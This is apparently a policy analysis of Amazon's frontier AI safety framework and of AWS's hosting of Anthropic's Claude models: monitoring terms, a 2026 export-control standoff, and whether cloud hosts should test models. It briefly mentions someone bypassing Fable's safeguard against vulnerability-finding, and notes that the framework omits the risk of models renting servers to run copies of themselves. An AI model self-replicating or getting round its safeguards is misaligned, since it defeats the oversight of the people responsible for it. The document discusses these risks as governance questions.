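*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers complained the new rules made the models hard to use with sensitive information. Anthropic and AWS responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS (2026) announced alongside Fable 5.1 in September. Until the end of 2026, eligible customers can use the models without having their conversations stored. After that, according to the AWS launch post, they will be able to keep the records in their own accounts, with automated review and no human reader. Anthropic's filters still check each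 request as it comes in, but until the new system is ready, nobody can look back over an eligible customer's requests for patterns.

AWS therefore monitors Claude more closely than it monitors Nova. That is reasonable if Claude is the more dangerous model, and Amazon has published results that put two Nova models below its thresholds. But Amazon adopted the stricter monitoring by accepting a condition that another developer set, rather than by applying its own framework.

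Not every maker sets such conditions. AWS itself sells several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the additional terms it lists for them are mostly links to the models' licences. Alibaba isn't among the twelve companies that METR found had published a frontier safety framework. No published framework from Alibaba or AWS sets a capability level at which sales of these models must stop. The practical risk is probably small, because the Qwen models on AWS's list date from 2025 and anyone can download them elsewhere. However, a much stronger model could be added to Bedrock in the same way.

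### The dispute over Claude in June 2026

Within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior US officials, according to one unnamed person cited in a Reuters story, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026). Amazon didn't confirm this. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that Amazon keeps those discussions private.

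On 12 June the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed someone had bypassed the safeguard against using Fable to look for software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities reliably, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

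Anthropic argued that the bypass had turned up only minor flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. It was judging uplift relative to other models, with the same shifting baseline as Amazon's own thresholds.

If the report about Jassy is right, Amazon thought a model on its own platform was risky enough to discuss with the government. But the framework gave Amazon no procedure for acting on that concern. It didn't require Amazon to test the model, have an executive make a decision or publish anything. Jassy may well have acted sensibly, and a warning to officials can protect people who use the model elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell what Amazon had found or whether it considered withdrawing the model from Bedrock.

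The day before Fable returned, AWS explained its approach in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its chief information security officer, Amy Herzog. Herzog writes that when AWS releases models, it considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to customers. She says AWS's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. When those protections detect a dangerous request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. AWS believed that Fable with these protections gave adversaries no "significant new security capabilities".

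This work is close to the safeguards evaluation that Amazon promises for its own models, and AWS deserves credit for it. But the post commits AWS to very little in future. Herzog says AWS will "keep iterating with our partners" and respond to changes in the industry. She doesn't set a threshold, promise to test the next hosted model or describe what would make AWS remove a model. The firmest commitments she mentions, on how quickly to deal with reported problems, are Anthropic's. She discusses only cybersecurity and doesn't refer to Amazon's framework.

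More specific rules may follow. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are working on a shared way to judge how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. That would give model hosts and makers a common basis for deciding when to act, though it would address failures after release rather than the decision to offer a model.

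### Testing for everyone, and fewer Nova models

When several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Amazon called for rigorous testing instead. Its spokesperson Tom Parnell said that a safe release depends on such testing and on strong safeguards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. He added that there would be risks if the industry didn't do this collectively, and that he expected companies to work with governments on suitable protections.

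Parnell was talking about models in general, not only Amazon's. Amazon could apply that principle by requiring evidence of testing from every company whose frontier models it sells. AWS has no known requirement of this kind. *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in November that AI safety couldn't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in using AI. For hosted models, though, the main power AWS publicly describes is suspending a customer, which resembles such a brake.

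The framework is now likely to matter for fewer Amazon models. In July, Amazon began winding down most of the Nova line, including Nova Premier (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Existing customers can keep using these models, but Amazon has moved its resources to a research group led by Pieter Abbeel to build one competitive frontier model.

Amazon promises new tests only before a major update, so a model that gets no major updates can stay in use for years without another test under the framework. That is a minor worry while better models are widely available. It matters more that the framework covers a shrinking share of the AI Amazon supplies, because Amazon has fewer models of its own and offers a growing number from other companies.

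The wind-down has also left the text out of date. The framework lists the "Amazon AGI SF Lab" among Amazon's investments in safety research, but Constantin reports that Amazon has shut its AGI Lab, apparently the same one.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

By April 2026 Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial goals. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. These figures come from an Amazon announcement summarised in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026). No figure has been found for the value of Amazon's stake since Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

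Amazon therefore gains from Claude's success, both as an investor in Anthropic and as its supplier of computing power, and Claude also helps bring customers to Bedrock. This gives Amazon a commercial reason not to withdraw a Claude model on its own initiative. The report about Jassy suggests that such interests don't always decide what a company does, because a warning to officials risked hurting a company in which Amazon had invested billions. They are still a good reason to write the rules down in advance, when no particular model or sum of money is at stake.

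### Whether the host should test as well

A model's developer can test it better than a company that hosts it can. Anthropic can examine Claude during training, try versions without safety training and retrain the model if it finds a problem. For Amazon to test Claude as thoroughly, Anthropic would have to give a version without safety training to a company that builds competing models. More people would also see any dangerous answers the tests produced.

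Companies would also duplicate each other's testing. Customers can get Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each ran an uplift study as large as the one on Nova 2.0 Lite, they would need about 3,200 participants in total to answer the same question. Their answers might also conflict, since each company would apply its own loosely worded threshold.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic further weakens the case for testing Claude twice, because a second test is most valuable when the tester has no stake in the result. An independent evaluator would be a better choice than the host.

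But a framework covers more than testing. The host decides whether to offer a model and can cut off one customer or all of them. On Bedrock, AWS also holds evidence of misuse that the maker never receives. If Anthropic's tests missed a danger and people began to exploit it through Bedrock, AWS might be the first to know. A rule that leaves everything to the maker makes no use of that evidence, and it works only if the maker has tested properly.

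Amazon could cover hosted models without repeating the makers' work or running new uplift studies. Before offering another company's frontier model, it could require the maker to have a published framework and recent test results for the three domains. It could also check that the safeguards work as configured on Bedrock, as its red team has already helped to do for Fable, and specify what evidence would lead it to suspend a model. The main drawback would be that Amazon might sometimes have to turn away a model that its competitors were selling.

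### How the cloud business shaped the document

Amazon's cloud business clearly influenced the security part of the framework. The security appendix fills three of the eight pages, and Amazon describes its protections largely in terms of AWS products. These include Nitro, custom hardware designed to prevent even AWS staff from accessing customers' computing, and the Key Management Service, which manages encryption keys. Amazon specifies that AWS keeps data centre entry records for at least ten years, but it does not specify how much uplift counts as material.

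Some of the appendix reads like a sales brochure. Amazon contrasts its login technology with that of "most cloud platforms" and calls its system of decoy computers for attracting hackers "likely the world's largest". But much of the appendix is relevant, because protecting a model's weights from theft requires strong encryption, hardware security keys, detailed logs and a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations. Amazon had years of experience with these measures, and it cites an outside review of Nitro's design. However, nearly everything in the appendix was already in place for ordinary cloud customers.

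In practice, these protections also extend to models the framework doesn't cover. AWS tells customers that their choice of model is "decoupled from security infrastructure", and Herzog advertises Bedrock's protection for model weights. Claude's weights on Bedrock therefore get much of the security Amazon describes, but the commitments on testing and release apply only to Amazon's own models.

Amazon's cloud business may also explain the framework's scope, but this is less certain. Amazon gives no reason for leaving out hosted models. The Seoul commitments are enough to explain the limit, but Amazon may also have had a commercial motive, because a wider framework could have obliged it to refuse models from its most important partners. Both explanations fit the framework's wording, so readers can't tell from it which mattered more.

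There is no direct evidence that Amazon's cloud business influenced its choice of risk domains. Of the five companies that covered all three domains in early 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran large cloud businesses, but OpenAI and Magic didn't. AWS has a strong interest in stopping cyberattacks, but nearly every other developer covered them too.

The omission of self-replication is better evidence that Amazon didn't design the list around its cloud, because such a list would probably have included the risk of models renting servers to run copies of themselves. No public document supports the more cynical explanation that Amazon left this risk out to avoid awkward questions about how well AWS checks who rents its servers.
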